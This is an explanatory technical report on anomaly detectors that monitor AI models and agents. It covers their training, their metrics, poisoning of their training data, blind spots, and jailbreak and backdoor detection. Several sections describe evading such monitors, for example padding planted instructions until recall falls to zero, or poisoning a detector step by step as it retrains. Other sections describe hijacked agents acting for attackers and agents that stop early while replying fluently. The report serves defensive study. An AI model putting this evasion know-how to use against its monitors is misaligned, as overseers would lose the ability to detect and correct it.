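# Autoencoders and recurrent networks for detecting unusual AI model behaviour: training, hardening and missed attacks

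## What the detectors do and how they are judged

Anomaly detection is the search for records that do not fit a pattern learned from earlier records. To monitor an AI model this way, developers use a second, usually much smaller program called the detector. They train it on normal data, meaning records of the AI model behaving as intended. The detector then gives each new record an anomaly score, which is higher the less the record resembles the normal data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a preset threshold. The alarm might send a finished session to a human analyst or prompt the driver of a self-driving car to take the wheel. Detectors are often autoencoders or recurrent networks, which are two kinds of neural network.

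### Why learn normal behaviour

The alternative is to look for known attacks. Computer-network security uses both approaches, and the *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) compares them. A "misuse" detector works from attack signatures, expert-written rules, or examples of attacks. If it learns from examples, someone must first label every attack in the training data correctly. An anomaly detector needs mainly normal data, and nobody has to pick out the attacks beforehand. However, its alarms show only that an observation lies far enough from normal, whereas a misuse detector can identify the attack it matched.

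For AI models, the main reason to accept that drawback is that nobody can write the full list. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) argues that the driving conditions that will defeat a self-driving car's neural network are unknown at training time almost by definition, because developers who knew of them would have used them to train a better network. An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client or a payment service) is in a similar position when it reads e-mail from strangers, but some of those strangers are deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

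The approach assumes that failures show up as abnormal behaviour, either in how agents run or in what they write. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *LumiMAS*, a monitoring system for groups of cooperating agents. Whether it holds varies a good deal from one task to the next.

### The two networks

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it. An encoder turns the input into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder expands that list back to full size. The list is too short to hold a plain copy, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training data. If it was trained only on normal data, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs poorly. The difference between the input and the rebuilt copy, called the reconstruction error, serves as the anomaly score. Stocco and colleagues show this on camera images from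 a simulated car. The error stayed low in sunshine like that of the training laps, rose moderately in light rain, and passed the anomaly threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drove off the road.

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. This helps because whether a step is unusual can depend on what came before it. For example, a payment is normal after a user has asked for one, but alarming if the agent has only opened a web page. The common kinds are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both contain small learned switches called gates. In an LSTM, one gate controls how much of the old memory to keep, and another controls how the current input changes it.

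A recurrent network usually produces an anomaly score in one of two ways. In the first, it predicts the next item, and the score is the gap between the prediction and what arrived. For example, the LSTM that Stocco and colleagues built predicted each camera frame from the frames before it. In the second, recurrent layers form both halves of an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds a whole sequence. Solomon and colleagues use LSTM autoencoders of this kind, as does *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a detector for agents' action plans. Its network also learns whether a plan fits the given task, because a well-formed plan can still be for a different one.

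### What there is to watch

The simplest thing to watch is the AI model's inputs, as with the camera frames above. This requires no change to the model and no access to its workings, so one detector design can serve many models. But the detector receives no information about what the model does with the input.

Activations, the numbers a neural network computes in its inner layers while processing an input, come closer to that. Recording them requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial model don't have. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for unusual activations in language models. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, did the same in a customer-service agent. They used activations from computations the agent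 was already performing, so monitoring required no extra calls to the model. Both teams relied mostly on statistical distance from normal activations rather than reconstruction error, so their results show more about how useful activations are for detection than about how well any particular detector network works.

Agents also produce a trace, the ordered record of their steps. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, define each step as a triple of the tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to it, and the observation it returned. *TraceAegis* (2025) notes that tool calls are practical to monitor because a company can collect them at the gateway they pass through, without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning, which the agent's supplier may want to keep confidential.

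Solomon and colleagues record detailed traces, logging the start and finish of every agent, each call to a language model and each use of a tool. One of their autoencoders takes figures such as running time and the amount of text processed, another takes the content of what the agents write, and a third takes the compressed output of the first two. An agent stuck in a loop should stand out in the running times, and one that has drifted off its task in the text.

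### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Abbasi and colleagues tested a GRU on traces that included some from agents an outsider had hijacked by planting instructions in text the agents read. The table scales their results to 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are attacks, and rounds to whole sessions. This GRU learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless sessions, which gives it an advantage over a detector trained only on normal data, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

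| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Normal session | 44 | 936 | 980 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 14 of 20, or 70% (68.2% before rounding). The miss rate is the share that raise no alarm, 6 of 20. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal sessions that raise an alarm, 44 of 980, or 4.5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, 14 of 58, or 24%. Prevalence is the share of all sessions that are attacks, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. For detectors meant to catch breakdowns rather than attackers, "failure" replaces "attack" in these definitions.

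The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse, and confusing them can make the detector look better than it is. At a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, 44 of the 58 alarms, about three in four, are false. This is because normal sessions far outnumber attacks, so 4.5% of 980 normal sessions produces more alarms than the 14 detected attacks out of 20. Precision therefore depends on how common attacks are. In the researchers' actual test set, where about half the sessions were attacks, the same recall and false-alarm rate give a precision of about 94%.

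Accuracy, the share of sessions that the detector classifies correctly, is close to useless when attacks are rare. The GRU classifies 950 of the 1,000 sessions correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly and miss every attack.

All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it doesn't depend on the threshold, AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has set a threshold, but it doesn't measure an analyst's workload. The GRU has an AUROC of 0.936, yet three in four of its alarms are false on the same kind of data.

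### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The driving experiments show fairly directly how far "unusual" differs from "harmful". Stocco and colleagues ran simulated cars through rain, snow, fog and darkness, which were absent from the training laps, and cut the recordings into stretches of about three seconds. For one driving network, with one variant of autoencoder as the detector, 196 stretches came shortly before the car crashed or left the road. The detector raised an alarm in 149 of them and missed 47.

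It also raised 304 alarms in the 2,274 stretches that led to no accident, a false-alarm rate of 13.4%. The rate was 4.2% on laps in the familiar conditions. Many of the extra alarms presumably came from unfamiliar weather that the car coped with anyway. Those alarms are correct as novelty detection, but they count as false because the experiment's aim was to predict crashes.

Odd but legitimate user requests also cause false alarms when detectors monitor agents. Solomon and colleagues add a second stage, in which a language model reads each flagged log and either assigns it a failure type or marks it as benign. This can reduce false alarms, but it cannot recover attacks that the first stage missed, because the language model receives only flagged logs.

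The opposite error, missing harm that looks ordinary, is harder to fix. Naagarajan and Streif tested an agent that serves simulated airline and retail customers, and studied what they call silent failures. In these, the agent stops before the job is done, no error appears, and the customer gets a fluent, polite reply. Of 596 failed runs, only 66 contained a step that demonstrably put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent had left something undone, which leaves little in the record that looks unusual.

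The detector, which measured how far the agent's activations strayed from those in successful runs, reached an AUROC of 0.787 across all 660 runs. On a smaller set of failures in which no tool had returned an error, its AUROC fell to 0.624, which is better than chance (0.5) but too low to rely on.

In the same experiment, the normal data were the successful runs, which made up only 64 of the 660. A detector trained on whatever the agent did most often would have learned to treat failed runs as normal.

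Johnston and colleagues found a still wider spread of results. They trained language models to answer questions properly when certain names appeared in the prompt, and by a faulty rule of thumb when other names did. They gave the detectors only easy, properly answered questions, then tested whether they could pick out the faulty cases among harder ones. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over the detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic. On judging whether a text was positive or negative in tone, the average was 0.53 and the best single result was 0.74. Most of the methods missed the faulty behaviour on that task, although the model had learned it. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

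### Three threats to keep apart

Any attacker in the cases so far has ignored the detector. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on AI partly by the stage at which they take place. It distinguishes poisoning, which tampers with training data, from evasion, which feeds altered inputs to a system already in use. A detector is vulnerable to both because it is a trained network. It can also fail without interference, when an unfamiliar attack happens to score low.

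A novel attack is of a kind that was not in the data developers used to train the detector or set its threshold. The attacker does not try to hide from the detector and may not know that one exists, so the test measures whether the attack looks unusual enough on its own to be detected. A detector trained only on normal data has seen no attacks in training, but its developers may well have tuned the threshold on a few familiar ones. A good score on those attacks is weak evidence that the detector will catch novel ones.

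A manipulated input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the detector score it wrongly. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in each attacked session, the GRU's recall fell from 68.2% to zero. Attacked sessions in the training data tended to contain short tool outputs, and an attacker can change their length at will. The researchers did not check whether the padded instructions would still hijack an agent, so the result applies only to the detector's scores, not to a complete attack.

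An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the defence in place. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations of agent monitors, and only one included adaptive attackers.

Instructions hidden in a web page are an altered input aimed at the agent. They count as a manipulated input here only if the attacker has also shaped them to get past the detector.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants records in the data from which the detector learns what is normal, so that a later attack looks familiar and scores low. The "memory poisoning" in Solomon and colleagues' list of threats is different because it contaminates the information an agent uses while it works, not the detector's training data.

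Success against one of these threats is poor evidence of success against the others. The GRU caught about two thirds of the attacks before the padding, but that rate was no guide to how little effort it would take to reduce it to zero. The threats also need different remedies. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause the largest error, defends against manipulated inputs but does not remove a planted record from the normal data. If the poisoning has worked, the attacker does not need to fool the detector later, because it already treats the attack as normal.

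## Collecting records of normal behaviour and keeping them clean

Before training a detector, developers have to choose what to record and decide which sessions count as normal. They also have to keep attacks and failures out of the records, because the detector will treat whatever it learns from as acceptable.

### What to record

The table compares five kinds of record. A token is a word or part of a word. Language models process text in tokens, and suppliers usually charge by the token.

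| Record | Who can collect it | Main cost | Failures that could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whoever runs the application | Storing users' private text or images | Unfamiliar conditions, planted instructions |
| Activations | Whoever runs the model itself | Very large volumes of numbers | Unusual processing behind an ordinary answer |
| Output text | Whoever runs the application | Privacy, plus a model to turn text into numbers | Drifting off the task, leaking information |
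| Tool calls | Whoever runs the tools or the gateway to them | Logging every tool in one format | Payments nobody requested, messages to strangers |
| Timing and token counts | Whoever runs the application or pays the bill | Very little | Loops, stalls, runaway sessions |

The choice often depends on access, because customers who rent a model usually cannot log its activations. A company that runs its own copy can, but activations take up a lot of space. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, storing them all takes about a quarter of a megabyte per token. Developers can store fewer layers or average the activations over a session, but this may discard the sign of a failure.

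No single type of record reveals all unusual behaviour. An agent can make a payment that nobody requested while writing a polite reply that looks normal on its own. It can also give a customer wrong advice without using a tool, which leaves nothing unusual in the tool log.

If records keep only a few summary figures per session, a detector can miss many attacks. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of labelled traces from hijacked and unhijacked agents, includes a deliberately simple detector that uses only six figures per session, such as the number of steps and the number of outside recipients. It flagged 88% of full hijacks, in which the agent works for the attacker for the rest of the session, but only 8% of partial hijacks, in which one or two bad actions occur among normal ones. It also flagged 10.5% of harmless sessions, so it was slightly less likely to flag a partial hijack than a harmless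 session.

*DriftNet* (2026), a larger network that evaluates each action in the context of the task, caught 98.6% of partial hijacks in a similar test, where the crude detector caught 11%. So the traces contained evidence of the hijacks, but the six figures left most of it out. Both detectors learned from labelled attacks, so a detector trained only on normal data may well do worse.

### Sampling normal sessions

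An agent's normal behaviour includes rare tasks as well as common ones. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 sessions with an airline's service agent are refunds and five are bookings for children travelling alone. A network trained on a random sample would learn almost nothing about those bookings and would raise false alarms on them. Developers can include a minimum number of sessions for each task, and cap the number from any one user so that a few heavy users do not define what is normal. The test set should still keep the natural mix of tasks, or its false-alarm rate will not match the rate in actual use.

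Someone also has to decide which sessions went well. The absence of an error message is weak evidence that a session succeeded, given the silent failures that Naagarajan and Streif found. User ratings can mislead too. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an attacker who repeatedly gives high ratings to answers that leak internal information, so that the model learns to leak when developers retrain it on the feedback. If developers also used ratings to pick normal data for a detector, the same attack would put the leaking sessions into the detector's training set.

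Developers then divide the sessions into a training set, a set for choosing the threshold and a test set. Related sessions must stay in the same set. If a customer asks for the same refund three times, the three traces will be nearly identical. With two of them in the training set and one in the test set, the network rebuilds the test trace well because it was trained on near-copies, and the measured false-alarm rate is lower than it will be for new customers. Similarly, near-copies of one attack in both the threshold set and the test set make recall come out too high. Grouping sessions by user or by task prevents both errors. The *DriftNet* evaluation, for example, shared no tasks between training and test data.

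Overlapping stretches of a single recording cause the same problem. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on sensor readings from a small water-treatment plant built for research. Their LSTM autoencoder read windows of 30 time steps. They split the recording before cutting it into windows, so no window contained both training and test data. For their ordinary autoencoder, they randomly assigned individual readings to training or testing, so readings taken moments apart could end up in both sets. They acknowledge this weakness, which may inflate that autoencoder's scores.

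### When the normal data are not clean

An autoencoder trained on supposedly normal data can also learn to rebuild anomalies mixed in with it. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, with zeros as the normal class and twos making up 5% of the training images. At first the error fell much faster for zeros because they were far more common. Once the network rebuilt zeros well, the large remaining errors on the twos drove most of the further learning. By the time training settled, after more than 4,000 passes through the data, the network rebuilt both digits about equally well.

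The damage showed up as false alarms rather than misses. Beggel and colleagues set the threshold so that 90% of the training images fell below it. As training continued, the detector flagged nearly all the anomalous twos in the test set, but also more and more of the normal zeros. Stopping training early did not solve the problem, because the network had not yet learned to rebuild zeros accurately.

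Their remedy starts from an "adversarial autoencoder", named for a contest between two networks during training, not for training on altered inputs. A second network learns to distinguish the encoder's compressed codes from random draws from a bell-shaped distribution, while the encoder learns to produce codes that the second network can't distinguish from those draws. Codes for normal images then tend to cluster near the centre of the distribution, and codes for unusual images tend to fall further out. The detector raises an alarm if an image has either a high reconstruction error or an unlikely code.

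Beggel and colleagues combine this with repeated cleaning. They first train the network on all the images. A standard outlier-detection method then marks roughly 2% of the training images as suspect based on their codes, and training continues without them. After ten rounds, in a final stage, they train the network to do badly on the fifth of the suspect images that it rebuilds worst.

They also ran the comparison with less contamination and with pictures of clothing, where T-shirts were normal and boots or pullovers were the anomalies. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of normal images that raise no alarm, so guessing scores about 0.5. The test anomalies are of the same kind as those in the training data.

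| Images and contamination | Plain autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | With repeated cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Digits, 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Boots, 1% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Boots, 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Pullovers, 1% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Pullovers, 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Cleaning helped most with pullovers, which look most like T-shirts. But cutting the contamination tenfold, to about six images in 6,000, made no difference to the plain autoencoder's scores, and there is no score for a plain autoencoder trained on perfectly clean images. Something other than contamination, perhaps the very long training, may therefore explain much of its poor performance. The experiment shows convincingly how an autoencoder can learn to rebuild anomalies, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a few in the training data will do.

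The cleaning step also suits uniform data, such as photographs of a single product. In an agent's logs, the sessions with the most unusual codes will include rare but legitimate tasks. Removing those sessions could bring back the false alarms that careful sampling prevents.

Ozbek and colleagues measured the harm more directly, because they also trained every detector on clean data. They then added readings from recorded attacks to the normal training data, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of its size. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The LSTM autoencoder had the best score of the eleven detectors when trained on clean data, 0.88, but fell to 0.44 with 1% contamination. The ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually, from 0.87 to 0.57 at 10%. Principal component analysis, a much older and simpler way of compressing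 data, started lower, at 0.81, but never lost more than 0.05.

Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold for each contaminated detector using clean, labelled data, so a badly placed threshold does not explain the losses. However, the planted readings and the test readings could come from the same attack, seconds apart. The results therefore apply to attacks that the detector had already learned to accept, and are weaker evidence of its ability to catch different ones.

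Nobody has established a generally safe level of contamination. *ContraLog* (2026), a detector for computer logs that uses a different kind of network, lost only moderate accuracy at up to 2% contamination, but its F1 score dropped to 0.62 at 5%. Developers also seldom know how contaminated their own data is. Ozbek and colleagues list ordinary ways that attacks can enter an archive of normal data, including missing labels, wrongly recorded attack times and careless merging of files. In an agent's logs, a successful hijack may also go unnoticed for months.

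Automatic cleaning is difficult because most methods need to know the share of contaminated records beforehand, according to *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026). The paper's method tracks how accurately the autoencoder reproduces each record during the first few passes through the training data. Beggel and colleagues saw autoencoders start to reproduce normal images more accurately than abnormal ones in this period.

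Another option is to check a small set of examples thoroughly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses such a trusted set. The method makes many small changes to the watched model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and measures whether the model's error on a new input rises and falls together with its error on the trusted examples. If not, the model is probably processing the new input differently. On language models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), the method consistently reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. It replaces the autoencoder altogether and requires access to the weights, so it does not help a company that can only log tool calls.

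### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Contamination can also be deliberate. An attacker who knows that a detector retrains on recent data can try to gradually shift what it classifies as normal. The main experiments use industrial sensors. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai gave an imaginary attacker control of one sensor in the same water-treatment plant. The attacker wants to report a false water level without raising an alarm, for example to make a tank overflow. The detector is an autoencoder that retrains periodically, but only on readings that raised no alarm, so the poisoned readings must also look normal. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

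Kravchik and Shabtai tried two ways of creating poisoned training data. The simpler one starts with normal readings and moves them part of the way towards the planned attack. If the altered readings raise no alarm, they join the training data, the detector retrains, and the attacker takes another step. If they do, the attacker tries a smaller step. The other method works backwards through the detector's training to calculate which change in the readings would best hide the attack. Either way, the attack succeeds only if the detector accepts the false readings and still raises no false alarms on normal ones.

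None of the ten recorded attacks got past the detector at full strength, but four did when Kravchik and Shabtai weakened them. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. Giving the detector two more related sensors stopped three of the four, and halving the threshold stopped the other. They concluded that such detectors are resilient. They suggest this is partly because physical laws link the sensors' readings, which makes it hard to fake one without contradicting the others.

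In the group's next study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) simulated seven attacks on water-level sensors at the same plant. The step-by-step method hid all seven from a detector that read two time steps at once, and six of the seven from detectors that read 10, 20 or 30. The comparison with the earlier study is inexact because the new one left out three attacks on flow and pressure sensors that poisoning had failed to hide before, and simulated the other seven by altering normal recordings. But the results show that the earlier resilience was not a general property of autoencoders. The remaining protection is mostly the effort required, since the attacker often had to supply more poison than there was original training data.

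Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the work to a simulated chemical plant that reacts to false readings as they arrive. They used between 4 and 11 batches of poisoned data to hide all four attacks until at least shortly before the plant shut down. This took considerable preparation, including an extra network to predict how the plant would respond. In tests on artificial signals, poisoned data made for an autoencoder failed against a different type of network in all 70 configurations, so an attacker who guesses the wrong design may fail.

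The same studies describe some defences. A lower threshold leaves less room for poison but may cause more false alarms. Reading longer sequences made poisoning harder and lowered the F1 score by only 2–4%. A third defence runs two detectors side by side, and either can raise the alarm. On artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 batches of poison to fool a detector that read two time steps and 5 to fool one that read 22, but 62 to fool both together.

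A search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no test in which researchers poisoned the AI agent logs that an anomaly detector learns from. *DriftGuard* (2026) deals instead with false entries in an agent's memory. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) is closer to such a test. It describes an attacker who plants content in the environment where developers collect traces, so that an agent trained on those traces learns a hidden harmful behaviour. The attacker never needs access to the training system. A detector trained on the same traces as normal data would presumably learn to accept that behaviour too.

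It is hard to predict whether a detector trained on agent logs would be easier to poison than one trained on water plant data. No physical law connects one tool call to the next, and anyone with an account can add sessions to the log without breaking into a sensor. But an outsider is unlikely to know the detector's design, weights and retraining schedule, all of which the attacker in these experiments knew.

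### When to retrain

Never retraining a detector is the simplest protection against gradual poisoning, but the detector then goes out of date. Kravchik and colleagues cite two sets of recordings from one industrial water testbed. Conditions had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one. AI applications change faster than water plants, and Solomon and colleagues had to retrain LumiMAS after some changes to the application it monitored. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested lost accuracy on tools that were not in their training data.

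Retraining only on records that raised no alarm, as in the water-plant experiments, is a partial solution. It forces an attacker to move slowly, but it also excludes the records most needed to update the detector. Suppose a company gives its agent a new calendar tool. Sessions that use the tool raise alarms and are left out of the training data, so the updated detector keeps flagging them. Someone has to review those sessions and add the harmless ones to the training data. *MCPShield* (2026), a security system for agents that use outside tools, also allows for harmless changes, such as a new web domain or a different number of tools, when it has a language model compare a server's recent behaviour with an earlier baseline.

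A fixed baseline is useful for autoencoders and recurrent networks as well. Gradual poisoning works because each version of the detector differs only slightly from the one before. Comparing the updated detector with the original, rather than with the previous version, would make the accumulated change easier to see, although legitimate changes would accumulate too. Developers can also test each new version on a fixed set of known attacks before deploying it. A drop in recall would be a reason to reject the update, but this check can miss poisoning meant to hide an attack outside the set.

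## Training an autoencoder on normal behaviour

After collecting and checking the normal records, developers turn each one into a fixed-length list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For an agent's session, the list might hold the running time, the number of tool calls and the number of tokens. Developers usually rescale each figure so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Otherwise a figure in the thousands, such as a token count, would outweigh the rest.

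### From a record to an anomaly score

The encoder g compresses the n numbers into a code of d numbers, z = g(x), and the decoder h rebuilds the record from it, x̂ = h(z). The narrow layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and usually applies a simple function to the results. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

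Training looks for weights that make the squared error small on the normal data:

loss = average over normal records of ‖x − x̂‖², where ‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

The training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. Developers usually stop when the loss on normal records outside the training set stops falling. The weights then stay fixed, and a new record's anomaly score is its squared error, s(x) = ‖x − h(g(x))‖². Some versions divide by n, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

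The bottleneck must be narrow enough to prevent the network from simply copying its input. But if it is too narrow, the network rebuilds even normal records badly, and the scores of normal and abnormal records overlap.

A variational autoencoder makes the code partly random. For each number in the code, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve they describe. The loss has an extra term:

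loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β · ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The sum runs over the numbers in the code, and β sets the term's weight. The term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. It pulls every code towards a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As a result, similar codes decode to similar records. As in Beggel and colleagues' adversarial autoencoder, a code far from the centre is itself a warning sign, and developers can include the term in the anomaly score.

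### An example with two features

Suppose each session has only two figures, the number of tool calls and the running time, both rescaled so that 0 is average. In normal sessions the two rescaled figures are equal, so every record lies on the diagonal line in the direction (1, 1), and both figures stay between −3 and 3. An autoencoder can reconstruct these records exactly from a single-number code if the encoder takes the average, z = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the decoder outputs that number twice, x̂ = (z, z).

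| Record | Code | Rebuilt copy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | (6, 6) | 0 |

The record (2, −1) is a session with many tool calls and an unusually short running time, perhaps because every call failed at once. Its error is correctly high. The record (6, 6) is twice as extreme as any normal session and could come from an agent stuck in a loop, yet its error is zero. The network's error always equals (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which depends only on the gap between the two figures. The network has learned how the figures relate to each other, but not how large they normally get.

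A check on the code would catch the loop, because 6 lies outside the normal range of −3 to 3. The same check would miss (2, −1), whose code of 0.5 is within that range. This is a good reason to use both scores, as Beggel and colleagues did.

### Why real autoencoders also rebuild anomalies

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. The training loss only penalises error on normal records, so it doesn't ensure high error on anomalies. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder, meaning one without nonlinear functions such as ReLU, reconstructs some anomalies with low error.

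A fully trained linear autoencoder can perfectly rebuild records that are arbitrarily far from the normal data. It keeps the d directions in which the normal data vary most, just as principal component analysis does. If those directions form the columns of a matrix V, the rebuilt copy of a record x (written as a row, with the average subtracted) is xVVᵀ. For any row c of d numbers, the record a = cVᵀ is rebuilt as aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a, because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The error stays zero as c grows and a moves further from the normal data.

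A network with ReLU can behave like a linear one outside the range of its training data, because past some point no further units switch on or off. On artificial data with two features, Bouman and Heskes found areas of very low reconstruction error well outside the training data, and in one case another between two clusters of normal points. Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid, which levels off at both ends, largely removed the distant areas but not the ones between clusters. Sigmoids also make deep networks harder to train.

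They then trained a larger autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. They decoded a point at the edge of the code space and got an image that resembled none of the three digits. The autoencoder rebuilt this image with an error of 0.014, while the best-rebuilt normal image had an error of 8.47. Plain copying cannot explain the low error, because a code of two numbers is too small to hold a copy of the image.

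These images came from a deliberate search, so they show that such blind spots exist but not how often real anomalies fall into them. Whether the blind spots appeared also depended on the choice of digits, the random starting weights and the number of passes through the data, so they are hard to rule out with a few ordinary tests. Bouman and Heskes advise developers to look for them by decoding many codes, feeding the results back through the autoencoder and checking any that it reconstructs with low error.

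Other remedies have limits too. Checking the code works in the two-feature example, but Bouman and Heskes warn that an anomaly can share a code with normal data. They also doubt that ARAE, a form of adversarial training, makes an autoencoder reliable, and they cite earlier work in which variational autoencoders completely missed some unfamiliar data.

### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

The most striking positive result comes from vision-language models, which take both images and text. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make such a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, detected jailbreaks almost perfectly with an autoencoder, using no jailbreaks in training.

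They first train a small classifier for each layer of the watched model, because their autoencoder does not take raw activations. Each classifier uses the activations e at the last token of the input to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe as sigmoid(w·e + b), where w and b are learned and the sigmoid maps any number to the range 0 to 1. They train the classifiers on 100 safe inputs (everyday questions about pictures) and 100 unsafe ones (openly harmful requests with matching pictures). They keep only the layers whose classifier is at least 90% accurate.

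Each input becomes a list of probabilities, one per layer. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the lists for 320 safe inputs, and the squared error of its reconstruction is the anomaly score. On average, the probabilities for jailbreaks fell between those for safe inputs and those for openly harmful ones. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that attackers tune a jailbreak to change the model's final output, which leaves traces of the harmful request in the middle layers.

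They tested the detector on three models with five attacks. HADES and JOOD disguise the request by building or transforming images, and MML scrambles it across text and image for the model to decode. VAJM and UMK make calculated changes to the pixels, and UMK also adds a calculated text prefix. The safe test inputs were 400 picture questions from SEED-Bench. In all 15 combinations of model and attack, the AUROC was at least 0.9997, and recall was at least 99.8% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

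Replacing the safe questions with 400 from MM-Vet2, a harder collection, lowered the results. The table compares the two tests, using a threshold set at the 90th percentile of errors on about 200 safe questions from another collection, MOAT.

| | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC, SEED-Bench | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Average AUROC, MM-Vet2 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.968 |
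| Lowest AUROC, MM-Vet2 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.891 |
| Threshold | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.041 |
| Mean error of safe questions, SEED-Bench | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Mean error of safe questions, MM-Vet2 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.080 |

Every attack in the tests had an error above the threshold, so the detector would have caught them all. On SEED-Bench, the published F1 scores of 0.985 to 0.995 correspond to false alarms on roughly 1–3% of safe questions. On MM-Vet2, however, the average error on safe questions was above the threshold for all three models. Liang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this case, but their published mean and standard deviation for CogVLM imply a rate of at least 13%, and the true figure is probably higher.

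A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In the weakest case, MML attacks on CogVLM, the AUROC was 0.891, but a threshold high enough to keep false alarms to 1% would probably miss nearly every attack. All the MML attacks had errors between 0.19 and 0.26, and about 11% of the safe MM-Vet2 questions had larger errors than a typical MML attack. GradSafe, an existing detector based on the model's gradients (how its error responds to small changes in its weights), reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the same attacks.

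*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the harder questions as the main test of the same method and adds a sixth attack. The average AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.984, and MML on CogVLM was again the weakest case, at 0.880. These results are still strong, and they are a better guide to the method's performance than 0.9997.

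### What the autoencoder contributed

This result depended on harmful examples as well as normal data. The autoencoder was trained only on safe inputs, but the classifiers that feed it had learned from 100 harmful requests. When Liang and colleagues removed the classifiers and gave the autoencoder raw activations, the average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, depending on the model. A value below 0.5 means that the autoencoder tended to rebuild jailbreaks better than harmless questions. Bouman and Heskes describe the same failure, but here it appeared in a realistic setting without anyone searching for it.

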